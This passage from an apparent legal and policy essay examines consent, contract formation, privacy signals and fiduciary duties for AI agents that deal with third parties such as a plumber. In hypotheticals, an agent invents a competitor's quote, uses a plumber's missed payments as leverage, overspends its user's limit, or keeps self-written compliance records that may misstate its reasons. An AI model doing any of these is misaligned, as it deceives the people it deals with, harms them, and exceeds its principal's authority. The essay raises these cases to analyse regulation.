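Companies can lose money in the same way. Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, although the airline's policy did not allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him the difference in fare, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

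### How a deal with a machine becomes a contract

Most contracts for small jobs don't have to be in writing, so a deal made over the phone is generally binding. Having software speak for one party changes this less than one might expect.

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted. It covers transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. Under Section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, including when the person does something that they are free to refuse and that they have reason to know will complete the deal. As Kadaboina (2026) notes in *Anumati*, people can therefore be bound by terms they have never seen.

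This rule was written for simple ordering systems, and it makes sense for them. Online shopping would be impossible if a company could back out of a sale because no employee had looked at the order. The rule is harder to accept when the software can generate its own wording and terms.

Suppose the woman with the leak told her assistant to spend no more than $200, and it agreed to $250. If the assistant were a person, agency law would start with its authority, which includes what the principal gave it and whatever it reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give a similar example, in which someone authorises an agent to spend $100 and the agent spends $150. If the agent had no authority to spend the extra $50, it has to pay that amount.

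Software can't pay the $50. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent. The loss must therefore fall on the woman, the plumber or the provider. The plumber has a good claim against the woman, because she sent the assistant to make a deal and he had no way of knowing about her limit. She might then try to recover the money from the provider, but its terms of service will probably rule that out.

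Section 10 of the same Act gives the plumber some protection against his own slips. A person who makes an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo it if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it, provided they report the error promptly and haven't benefited from the deal. That would probably help the plumber if he typed $15 instead of $150 into an assistant's chat window, but not if he meant to say $110 and later realised that the assistant had talked him into it. He would then have to rely on the ordinary law of fraud and misrepresentation, which covers false statements of fact but not skilful haggling.

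The law also treats the plumber's promise as equally binding whether he made it to a person or to a machine, but the debt collection study suggests that he may not feel equally bound. If he told a machine he would come on Friday, he might drop the job for a better one more readily than if he had told a person, and the woman's leak would go unrepaired even though she had a contract.

### What the plumber agreed to

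When the plumber answered the phone, he agreed to very little beyond finding out who was calling and why. When he quoted a price, he could expect the caller to haggle and to be less than frank about how much the woman would pay. All of this would be true with a human caller, and it seems fair to apply it to an assistant that identifies itself.

None of it covers an invented quote from a competitor, because customers aren't entitled to invent one either. It also doesn't cover using his missed van payments against him, if the assistant has found out about them, or steering the conversation to booking software that the assistant's provider sells. The company that wants to sell him the software has an even weaker claim, since he advertised to find customers, not suppliers.

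Most of the uncertainty lies in between. The plumber may not mind that an assistant is calling nineteen others, or that it will keep haggling for as long as he stays on the line, but he would probably quote differently if he knew. Riedl and Desai point out that disclosure to the other side matters in agency law partly because it lets them decide whether to do business with the principal. A plumber still waiting for the woman to pay for last year's job would certainly want her name.

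An assistant could cover most of this in about fifteen seconds: "I'm an AI assistant calling for Anna Reed on Mill Street. She has a leaking pipe. I'm asking several plumbers for quotes, and I may try to negotiate. Is that all right?" If the plumber says that his price is $150 and that he doesn't haggle, he has agreed to give a quote and refused to bargain. The assistant can then accept the price or thank him and hang up.

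## Can software give or refuse consent on a person's behalf?

If a hundred AI assistants a month each take fifteen seconds to introduce themselves, the plumber spends 25 minutes listening to introductions. He could avoid this by stating his terms once and letting software answer each request. Browsers already do something similar for tracking. So far, software has been better at refusing on people's behalf than at agreeing, and companies have largely ignored its refusals unless a law required them to comply.

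### Refusing tracking through the browser

A preference signal is a machine-readable message that states a person's choice once for many parties. The main one in use is Global Privacy Control, which a group of publishers, browser makers and privacy researchers launched in 2020. It works like this:

1. The person turns on a setting in the browser or installs an extension.
2. Each time the browser requests a page, it adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to the request. The line is the same for everyone who uses the setting.
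3. The website's server reads the line, or code on the page checks the setting.
4. The website stops selling that visitor's data or sharing it for targeted advertising, and tells the advertising companies it works with.

An earlier signal, Do Not Track, worked in almost the same way. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and most major browsers offered it within a few years. But no law required websites to obey it, and advertisers and privacy groups never agreed on whether obeying it meant that companies had to stop collecting the data or only stop showing targeted advertisements.

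In 2012 Microsoft turned Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertising groups said they would ignore the signal because it no longer showed that a user had made a choice. Their objection was self-interested but valid. A 2013 California law only required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by saying it did nothing. The web's main standards body abandoned Do Not Track in 2019.

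California has since given Global Privacy Control the legal force that Do Not Track lacked. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must treat the signal as a valid request to opt out of the sale and sharing of personal data. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle allegations, including that it ignored the signal, and the farm-supply chain Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in 2025 over similar failings. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

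Global Privacy Control saves people the trouble of answering consent requests, but it still has to be enforced, because many websites don't comply. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025), Katherine Hausladen and colleagues repeatedly crawled 11,708 sites from California. Fewer than half of the sites that should have honoured the signal fully recorded the opt-out in the codes they use to pass people's choices on to advertisers. Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers for *Mixed Signals* (2025), and 12 of them appeared to ignore the signal. Compliance is far better than it was with Do Not Track, but not obviously better than with European "reject all" buttons.

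### Article 88b

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a stronger signal as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have let people set their preferences in a browser or digital identity wallet, and required websites to accept either a yes or a no. According to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, websites would have had 24 months to comply, and large browser makers 48 months to build in the signal. Media companies would have been exempt from obeying the signal. A companion article, 88a, would have barred websites from asking again for six months after a refusal.

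The EU's data protection regulators strongly supported the aim of reducing consent fatigue, and the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* mentions automated signals as a way to do this. But on 18 June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped Article 88b from its draft. Germany, France and Poland had asked for the removal, according to noyb, which blamed lobbying by Google.

On 10 September, 19 organisations published an open letter under the slogan "Kill the cookie banner". The signatories included noyb, the European consumer federation BEUC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They asked the governments to restore the article, members of the European Parliament to find a compromise, and the Commission to defend its own proposal (Rijo 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*).

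On 21 October the governments kept to their earlier view and agreed a position that deletes both articles and leaves cookies under the ePrivacy Directive (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Websites would no longer need consent for six listed purposes, such as measuring their audience, and would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Germany thought three months was enough, and voted against the position along with Austria and Estonia (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

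Parliament could still restore the signal. It expects to settle its position in February 2027, before it can start negotiating with the governments. The two members in charge of the file must work through more than 1,500 amendments and disagree about the whole package, according to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while her conservative colleague Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda". If Parliament prevailed and kept the original timetable, websites would have to obey the signal from 2029 at the earliest.

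#### The case for the signal

The signal would spare people many prompts. According to noyb's *Open Letter*, Europeans spend hundreds of millions of hours a year on consent banners, and in the model by Farronato and colleagues, one choice in the browser was worth far more to people than a fairer banner. The signal would also make refusals more genuine, because a website can't hide a button that is in the browser. People could still make exceptions for sites they like. Regulators would benefit too, since a crawler could send every website the same refusal instead of finding and clicking a different button on each.

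#### The case against it

Opponents' most concrete argument is that European businesses would lose advertising revenue. A study by Implement Consulting Group, commissioned by Google, estimated that consent rates would fall by 60% to 65% and that these businesses would lose €40 to €50 billion a year. The study used Apple's request for iPhone users' permission to track them as its model. noyb replied that the study assumes a single off switch for all tracking, whereas the Commission's proposal allowed people to consent to particular sites and purposes.

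The two sides disagree less about the figures than their rhetoric suggests. noyb argues that manipulative banners produce consent rates of up to 90%, although only 3% to 10% of people want tracking. If so, an effective signal could cut consent by even more than Google's consultants predicted. Their main disagreement is about whether businesses should be able to count on income from consent that people wouldn't give if refusing were easy. The loss to society would also be smaller than €50 billion, because a customer who never sees one shop's advertisement may buy the same thing from another.

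The second worry is that browser makers would become gatekeepers. Media groups argued, in Advanced Television's *Media raises concerns on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), that the Omnibus article would shift control to browsers and stop publishers from asking their own readers, and that the exemption for media was too narrow to help much. The worry is reasonable, because a badly designed browser setting could mislead far more people than a badly designed banner on one site. Google makes the most popular browser and sells advertising, but it evidently didn't expect to gain from this power, since it wanted the article deleted.

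Google also called the signal a "proven-failed architecture" in a position paper that Heer (2026) quotes in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*. This argument is weak. Do Not Track failed mainly because websites were free to ignore it, and Article 88b would have required them to obey the signal.

The hardest objection to answer is that a general "yes" is not specific enough to be consent. In a joint statement with other Polish business groups, Lewiatan (2026) argued that a browser can effectively pass on a "no" to every website but will struggle to deliver a "yes" that satisfies the GDPR. Supporters point to Advanced Data Protection Control, a signal that lets people agree to particular purposes for particular companies. That solves the technical problem, but people must still either make those choices one at a time, which returns them to answering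 requests, or make them in bulk, which makes the consent general again.

### Standing rules for one's own agent

Users can also decide in advance what their own agents may do. The woman with the leak could let her assistant contact tradespeople but not her neighbours, and spend up to $200 on repairs. She could also have it ask her about anything unusual, such as paying a deposit.

A rule like this is only an instruction unless something other than the agent enforces it. South recommends building on OAuth, the system that lets you give an app permission to read your calendar. The user approves a list of permissions on the calendar company's own page, and the company gives the app a digital key that works only for those permissions. If the user hasn't permitted deletion, the company's server blocks an agent's attempt to delete the calendar, whatever the agent has inferred about the user's wishes.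 The user can cancel the key later without changing a password.

This works well inside one organisation and less well when an agent works for days, deals with several companies or serves several users who have different permissions. Other companies also often can't tell an agent's actions from its user's. South would replace this impersonation with delegation, in which the agent has its own identity and proves whom it acts for and what it may do. This would also help the plumber, who could check that a caller really represents Anna Reed. The proof should not reveal her $200 limit, though, because he could then set his price to match it.

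Good rules are also hard to write in advance. Security engineers try to give a program only the access it needs, but nobody can predict everything a flexible agent will need. If the plumber wants a photo of the pipe, the woman must either have already given her assistant access to her photos or deal with another request. Users also often give vague instructions. Someone who forwards a long email thread to an agent and asks it to sort things out leaves the agent to work out its own permissions. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules first later approved more requests that exceeded the task.

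#### The Anumati protocol

Agents also accept other parties' terms on their users' behalf. Kadaboina, who once built a system for recording which terms of service customers had accepted, found that the median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved that people had clicked, but not that they had understood or complied. Kadaboina's protocol, Anumati (Sanskrit for "consent"), takes advantage of the fact that software can read every clause. It uses three kinds of record:

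- A policy document lists a service's terms clause by clause, with a version number and a digital fingerprint that reveals any change.
- A consent record has an entry for every clause, noting whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it. The service must block any function that a disputed clause governs, but the agent can go on using the rest.
- An adherence event records each action the agent considers, the clause that applies, the agent's decision and its reasons. The agent can go ahead, stop or refer the question to someone else.

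Suppose a directory of plumbers forbids agents from keeping the phone numbers they look up. Under Anumati, an assistant would have to record that it had read this clause and check it again before saving a number. If the directory changed its terms in June, the record would show which version the assistant had accepted in May.

Kadaboina used a model checker, a program that tests a design for logical errors, to verify that an agent can never use a service without recorded consent. But this only shows that the protocol's rules are consistent. The agent still writes its own records, and it could misread a clause or give a plausible reason unrelated to what it did. Signatures show whether someone altered a record later, but they can't show that the agent's original entry was true.

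### Does a program's "yes" count as consent?

The GDPR's preamble accepts that people can consent by choosing technical settings, so software may pass on a decision that the person has made. It is much more doubtful that software may make the decision, because consent has to express the person's own wishes. The conditions for valid consent come out unevenly:

- Free: a program can refuse a hundred requests without getting tired or feeling rude. It can't help if refusing costs money the person doesn't have.
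- Specific: the preamble expects people to know at least who wants their data and for what purposes. A rule written in May can't name a company that the person first comes across in June.
- Informed: an agent can read the 8,000 words about advertising partners that no visitor reads. But the law requires the person to be informed, so the agent would have to pass on the important parts.
- Unambiguous: a setting that the person deliberately chose can qualify. One that the provider turned on by default can't.
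- Revocable: software does best here, because it could withdraw a hundred consents at once if it kept a list of them.

An agent could also predict what its user would want. If it were right 90% of the time and its user visited 53 new websites a week, as participants in the banner experiment did, it would give about five wrong answers a week. The user can usually fix a mistaken refusal by changing the answer when something doesn't work. After a mistaken acceptance, the data has already been shared, and the user may never find out. It therefore makes sense to let an agent refuse freely, but accept only within rules its user has set, and ask the user about the rest.

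Few companies may want to build such an agent. The Brussels think tank Bruegel notes that industry has little incentive to develop tools that strengthen users' control over consent, and that the Commission's proposal mentions AI agents only briefly. Bruegel suggests that the EU fund research into such tools or certify trustworthy ones.

### Telling other people's agents whether to call

None of this protects the plumber, who doesn't use any of the agents that call him. He could publish a notice for agents to check before they call: repair jobs only, between five and seven, one call per household, no haggling. Someone who never wants to hear from an agent could publish a refusal.

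Websites have had a notice like this since the 1990s, a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should stay away from. Obeying it is generally voluntary. Kadaboina cites a 2025 survey of 30 AI agents. The developers of only six said their crawlers respect the file, and the developers of 16 gave no clear answer. A contact notice would probably be no more effective without a law behind it.

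Most private individuals have no website to put a notice on, so they would need a registry of phone numbers and email addresses, like the Do Not Call Registry but with more options than a plain refusal. The Federal Trade Commission declined to set up a Do Not Email registry in 2004 because it expected spammers to use it as a list of working addresses. A safer registry would never release its list. An agent would submit one number and get back that person's terms. The registry would have to identify whoever was asking and limit their searches, or a spammer could try every possible number.

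The plumber also can't enforce his terms if he can't tell who sent an agent. A household could get around a limit of one call, for example, by posing as a new household each time. The provider could solve this by checking who its users are and attaching a signed code to each call. A household's code would be the same each time it called that plumber but different for every other recipient. The plumber could then block the household without learning its name, and nobody could use the codes to track it across recipients.

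Someone would need to be penalized when an agent ignored the terms, and the provider is the obvious choice because it can check the registry before every call. For people who run their own agents, the recipient's phone could enforce the terms by not ringing for calls without a valid code. That would also block some people with good reasons to hide their identity, such as a whistleblower calling a journalist. Many phones already have a less strict option, which asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the phone rings.

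### Charging strangers for attention

Recipients could also ask for money. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006), Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed an "attention bond" for email. Before sending a message, a stranger deposits a sum the recipient has chosen. After reading the message, the recipient keeps the money or returns it. People on the recipient's contact list pay nothing.

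Suppose the plumber asks for a bond of 20 cents. A woman whose assistant calls about a leak risks 20 cents, and gets it back if he is glad to get the call. At the same bond per call, a company that makes a million unwanted sales calls must deposit $200,000, and loses all of it if every recipient keeps the money.

More generally, if a call earns the caller g on average, the bond is b, and a share k of recipients keep it, the calls lose money when

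k × b > g

If a sales call earns 10 cents, a 20-cent bond makes the calls unprofitable once more than half of the recipients keep it. Under American law, only one successful lawsuit in 5,000 calls would deter the same company, but suing takes months and keeping a bond takes one tap. A bond also works against shell companies and callers abroad, because they have to hand over the money before the phone rings and the recipient doesn't need to know who they are.

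Loder and colleagues argued that a bond could leave people better off than a perfect spam filter. A perfect filter would block a message that would earn its sender $1 and waste 20 cents' worth of the recipient's time. If the sender could instead post a 30-cent bond, and the recipient kept it, the sender would be 70 cents better off and the recipient 10 cents better off. A bond can also work better than a flat 20-cent tax on every message, which might discourage a stranger from writing to say that they had found someone's wallet. A bond would not discourage a stranger who expected the money back.

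A bond that stops mass sales calls won't necessarily stop assistants from collecting too many quotes. If plumbers' quotes are spread evenly between $100 and $200, the nth quote lowers the expected best price by

$100 / (n × (n + 1))

The twentieth quote still saves about 24 cents, so an assistant would call all twenty plumbers even if each kept a 20-cent bond. With a $5 bond it would stop at four, because the fourth quote saves $5 and the fifth only $3.33. The town's hundred households would then make 400 calls instead of 2,000. But a $5 bond would be an obstacle to a poor person who needs a plumber, a charity with a limited budget, or a student writing to a professor.

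Some recipients would also abuse the system. A plumber might keep every bond, even from customers he was glad to hear from, though people would find out. Fraudsters could list thousands of fake plumbers and collect 20 cents from every assistant that called them. The company holding the bonds would have to check that recipients were real, and its fees on each payment could easily exceed 20 cents unless it combined many payments into one.

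LinkedIn runs a version of this with credits. Paying members spend a credit to message a stranger and get it back only if the stranger replies within 90 days. LinkedIn can do this because it controls every message on its network. Nobody has that control over the telephone system, and a plumber who demanded bonds on his own would lose customers to the nineteen others who didn't. Phone companies or the largest agent providers would probably have to introduce bonds for everyone at once.

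## Which acts should be forbidden whatever people agree to?

A plumber who charges strangers for calls, or lets software screen them, will get fewer calls, but a caller who gets through can still lie to him. Requiring consent does little about this, because people don't knowingly agree to be lied to. The alternative is to forbid some acts even if the person has agreed to them. The case for this is good for deception and for pressure on people in trouble, but much weaker for most of what AI agents do.

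### What can lift a prohibition

Prohibitions differ in what makes the forbidden act lawful again:

- The person's consent lifts a default prohibition. The American rule against AI voice calls to mobiles works this way.
- Only purposes listed in the law lift a purpose-limited prohibition. The text of the EU's AI Act on the Future of Life Institute's website forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. An employee who would happily let the office software track their mood can't opt in.
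- Neither consent nor a good purpose lifts a fully non-waivable prohibition. The American ban on peonage is one example, and the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation comes close.

Whether consent can make an act permissible can depend on who is affected, as a recent amendment to the European Union's AI Act shows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids AI systems from generating realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, which an adult can give. Companies that offer a tool for making such images need a reliable way to collect and prove consent. The amendment also forbids AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, to which neither a child nor a parent can consent, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as police investigations and safety testing. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

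Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, bans companies from selling sensitive data, such as people's health information or precise location, even if the person consents. Many other states allow such sales with consent.

The other law is California's Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing personal conversation. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop these chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human, or encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot (Gonzalez, 2026, *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR*). Parents can change some default settings, such as time limits and notifications (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*), but they don't appear to be able to permit the forbidden conversations.

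### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so people don't have to object first. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

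Suppose a letting agency's AI agent rejects applicants for a flat without anyone looking at their applications. If the agency relies on an applicant's consent, she can still give her side, contest the decision and demand that a person step in. Her consent lifts the prohibition on fully automated decisions but does not waive these safeguards. This is sensible because someone who badly needs a flat will probably agree to whatever the form asks.

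Article 22 would rarely help the plumber. An assistant that picks a cheaper competitor has made an automated decision about him, but losing one $150 job is unlikely to count as a significant effect. If a directory's software automatically removed him and he lost most of his customers, he would have a better case.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, including its test for when a contract makes an automated decision necessary. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the change. Parliament has not yet settled its position, so the original article still applies.

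### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is the closest thing to a general ban on manipulation by agents. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break it down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
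3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, so it could cover an agent that learned during training that invented deadlines get results. It can also protect people who notice the manipulation but can't resist it. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission thinks such heavy penalties are a reason to interpret the ban narrowly.

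The ban requires significant harm, which excludes most of what might happen to the plumber. Suppose a company's agent invents a competitor's quote, and the plumber takes $40 off his price. The agent has deceived him and changed his decision, but losing $40 is hardly significant. The number of people affected counts towards significance, but the European Commission also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. An agent could therefore cheat a million plumbers out of $40 each without clearly breaking the ban. Ordinary laws against fraud would still apply.

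The article contains no exception for consent, but consent can affect whether a technique counts as manipulative. The Commission says, for example, that a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language is not manipulative if people are told what it does and freely choose to use it. AI may also use subliminal techniques in psychological treatment if the patient explicitly consents and the treatment meets medical standards. In both cases, people want the result and know roughly how they will get it. Someone who accepts terms of service that mention "persuasive techniques" knows neither the intended result nor the method, so a provider can't get around the ban by adding such a clause.

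Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission thinks such a situation may include being deep in debt.

There is little evidence yet on how well these bans work. They have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only in August 2026. When the European Commission reviewed the bans earlier that year, member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them.

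### When consent is not enough

The American law professor Nancy Kim uses "consentability" for the question of which acts people can consent to and which the law should let them consent to. In *A Consentability Framework*, Kim (2019) starts from the idea that consent exists to protect autonomy, so the state should also use autonomy as the standard for deciding whether to stop someone from consenting. She treats consent as a matter of degree. It requires knowledge, a voluntary choice and a deliberate sign of agreement, and each of these must be stronger the more an act threatens someone's autonomy.

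Kim's hard cases are mostly about the body, such as extreme body modification and assisted suicide, but the idea also applies to agents. A plumber who agrees to haggle over $40 risks very little, so a casual "sure" is enough. A man who lets a lender's agent use all its information about his debts has much more to lose, so his consent needs to be stronger than the plumber's. It will probably be weaker, because his debts make it harder for him to refuse.

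A ban makes most sense in three situations. One is when people can't reliably consent to an act, because the act depends on their ignorance or because they are in no state to judge it.

Another case is an act that harms someone other than the person who agreed to it. A father might agree to take part in an experiment in which an agent imitates his daughter's voice, but the daughter has not agreed. In *Consentability*, Kim also considers harm to "collective autonomy", using smoking as one example.

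The last case is when people are punished for refusing. Suppose a directory of twenty plumbers ranks them higher if they accept calls from agents at any hour. Each plumber has a reason to agree, because those who refuse lose jobs to those who don't. Once all twenty have agreed, none has an advantage, and they all get midnight calls about dripping taps. The users gain little, since most could have waited until morning. A ban on non-urgent night calls would let the plumbers sleep without losing jobs to each other, which none could do by refusing alone. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point in 1973 about ice hockey players, who went without helmets to keep a small advantage but might have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

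### The case against bans

#### Paternalism

The most obvious objection is that adults should decide for themselves. *Autonomy & Self-Actualization* (2020), a response to Kim, points out that autonomy includes the ability to make choices against one's own interests.

This objection is weak against a ban on invented quotes, which restricts the caller and leaves the plumber free to do everything he wanted. It is also weak against the ban on night calls, if the plumbers themselves would vote for it. But a lonely adult may want a chatbot that flatters them, know exactly what it is, and harm nobody by using it. Forbidding such a chatbot would be plainly paternalistic, which is a good reason to limit such bans to children, as Adam's Law does.

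#### Lost benefits

Broad bans can also stop things that people want. If the law banned AI voice calls altogether, pharmacies could not use them to remind patients about prescriptions, and a man who had lost his voice could not have an AI assistant phone a plumber.

A ban on bargaining by agents would cost users money. If assistants could collect only three quotes instead of twenty, the town's hundred households would lose about $20 a month each, or $2,000 in total. The town as a whole would lose less, because much of the $2,000 would go to the plumbers.

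California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have prohibited companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. DLA Piper (2025) reports that he thought the bill was so broad that it might amount to banning children from using chatbots. Hardly any company could promise that a chatbot will never say something harmful. Adam's Law, which he signed the following year, instead requires reasonable measures.

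The best reply to this objection is to ban particular acts instead of a whole technology. A ban on posing as a relative does not affect the patient who wants a reminder or the man who has lost his voice.

#### Free speech

In the United States, a ban may also violate the First Amendment. The leading case on automated calls is *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Congress had amended the robocall law in 2015 to exempt calls made to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government, such as many student loans. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls to mobiles argued that the law now favoured debt collection over political speech, and asked the Supreme Court to strike down the whole restriction.

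Six justices agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional, but seven voted to remove only the exemption and keep the restriction. The consultants still couldn't make the calls without consent, and now the debt collectors couldn't either. Exceptions that depend on what a call is about are therefore risky. An exemption for political calls alone, such as the one Club for Growth has requested, might face a similar challenge from callers it leaves out.

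The restriction that survived was a consent rule, and such rules have an advantage in American courts because they leave the decision to the listener. In 1970, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop mail from particular senders. A ban that applies regardless of consent also blocks speech that people want to hear, so courts are likely to demand a stronger justification. Bans on lying to get money are the safest, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud. A ban on flattery would be much easier to challenge. Even protecting children isn't always a sufficient justification. In 2011, the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children.

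European law allows more restrictions on speech, but they must be proportionate. The European Union defended its ban on intimate images partly by pointing out that the ban doesn't apply when the person depicted consents.

### Are bans easier to enforce?

A ban doesn't help anyone find the offender. The company near Toulouse made its 3,377 calls about energy renovation even though France had banned such calls, with or without consent.

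But once someone has found the caller, a ban removes the argument about whether the recipient agreed. To see how much this can matter, let f be the chance that someone traces and challenges an unlawful call, and s the chance that the company then fails to defend itself with a record of consent. The chance of a successful claim is

p = f × s

If a company earns 10 cents a call and pays $500 for each successful claim, more than 1 call in 5,000 has to lead to a successful claim before the calls lose money. Suppose the company can be traced and people challenge 1 call in 2,000. Under a ban, every challenge succeeds, so the calls lose money. Under a consent rule, a company that had bought its consent in bulk might defeat four challenges out of five by producing a ticked box. Only 1 call in 10,000 would then lead to a successful claim, and the calls would remain profitable. A ban works no better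 than a consent rule against callers nobody can trace, because claims against them would almost never be paid.

This advantage disappears if the ban depends on effects that are hard to prove. Under the AI Act, a regulator that accuses a company of manipulation must show distorted behaviour and likely significant harm, even though it doesn't have to argue about consent. Under Adam's Law, a family that sues must show actual harm. Gonzalez notes that a financial loss has to exceed $1,000 and emotional harm has to amount to "serious emotional distress", which the law doesn't define. Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data is simpler because it only requires proof that the company sold the data.

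Simple bans are also easier to build into an agent than consent rules. A provider can train its agent never to claim to be someone's daughter, and the agent can follow that ban without knowing anything about the person who answers the phone. To follow a consent rule, the agent needs an accurate record of what each person has agreed to.

### Sorting the acts

The table lists what the law should probably be, rather than what it is now, for each of the main things an agent might do to the plumber and for some harsher acts.

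| What the agent does | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the plumber's advertised number about a leak | Opt-out | He advertised to get such calls |
| Texts a neighbour once for a recommendation | Opt-out | Neighbours do this anyway, and it takes little time |
| Haggles over a price he has quoted | Opt-out | Customers often haggle, and he can say he doesn't |
| Calls to sell him booking software | Opt-in | He advertised for customers, not suppliers |
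| Advertises the provider's own products during a call about a leak | Opt-in | He agreed to talk to a customer |
| Invents a competitor's quote | Ban | It works only if he doesn't know |
| Uses his missed van payments to push his price down | Ban | Refusing permission could itself suggest that he needs money |
| Poses as someone's relative | Ban | The person deceived can't consent, and the relative hasn't |
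| Calls a debtor at night | Opt-in | Some people work late and prefer it |
| Threatens or harasses a debtor, at night or at any other time | Ban | Debtors are badly placed to refuse |
| Contacts a recently bereaved person to sell something | Ban for a limited time | Grief makes it hard to judge an offer |

Haggling is the hardest of the everyday acts to judge. An opt-in rule would spare the plumber some unwelcome conversations, but it would add a question to every call, and he can already refuse easily.

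The ban on posing as a relative should cover only deception. As an example of a deceptive technique, the European Commission describes a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. By contrast, a woman who asks a chatbot to speak in her late mother's voice knows that it isn't her mother. She can probably judge better than a legislature whether this is good for her.

Under a 1977 American law, debt collectors generally may not call before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. unless the debtor has agreed to this directly with the collector, so a clause in the original loan contract is not enough. The law also bans harassment, even when the debtor has agreed to late calls. But it mostly doesn't cover lenders that collect their own debts, and this gap matters more now that an AI agent can call at 3 a.m. for the same price as at noon.

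Grief is the hardest of these to define. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't cover it, because the Commission excludes situations such as loneliness that anyone may experience. The Act's more general ban on manipulation might cover it, but only if the harm is significant. A simpler model is a Florida rule that barred lawyers, for 30 days after an accident, from writing to victims and their families to offer their services. The Supreme Court narrowly upheld it in 1995. A similar rule for sales agents would still let a widow call a funeral director herself. It would also be fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator would only need to compare the dates of the death and the sales call.

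## Would duties of loyalty protect people better than consent?

A ban has to name the act it forbids, but nobody can list in advance every way an agent might work against someone. Fiduciary law deals with this by requiring people who hold power over someone else's affairs to use it for that person's benefit. Several legal scholars, and at least one American senator, want the companies behind AI agents to owe their users a similar duty. Such a duty would probably protect users better than another consent form, but it would do much less for the plumber and could even leave him worse off.

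### What a fiduciary owes

Suppose the leak has ruined the ceiling of the flat below, and the woman hires a lawyer to deal with the neighbour's claim. She can't easily judge the lawyer's work, she has to reveal things she would rather keep quiet, and the lawyer can settle the claim in her name. The law responds with three main duties:

- Loyalty: the lawyer has to put her interests first, and can't take money from the neighbour's insurer for settling on bad terms.
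- Care: the lawyer has to do the work competently, which includes reading her insurance policy and meeting deadlines.
- Confidentiality: the lawyer can't tell the other side how much she would be willing to pay.

Brokers and other agents owe similar duties. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent with $10,000 to spend on 100 widgets who finds a seller asking $9,000. A shop in that position could charge $10,000 and keep the difference, but an agent can't, even though the buyer would get what they asked for at a price they had accepted.

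A client signs an agreement with her lawyer, but the lawyer's duties to her come from the law, and she can't sign all of them away. Under American ethics rules, a lawyer can't represent both sides of the same lawsuit, even if both clients agree. A lawyer also can't have a client give up the right to sue over future mistakes unless another lawyer represents her in making that agreement.

Ordinary agents have more freedom. Someone who hires a broker may allow a conflict of interest, but the broker must first disclose the important facts and deal fairly. The permission must also cover a particular transaction, or a type of transaction the client could reasonably expect, rather than any conflict that might arise. Contracts can still narrow an ordinary agent's duties quite a lot. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, notes that courts generally uphold such terms if the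 client consented, and that this is why legislatures have made some duties of lawyers, financial advisers and California talent agents non-waivable. A duty of loyalty would protect users very little if a provider could remove it in its terms of service.

### From information fiduciaries to murky consent

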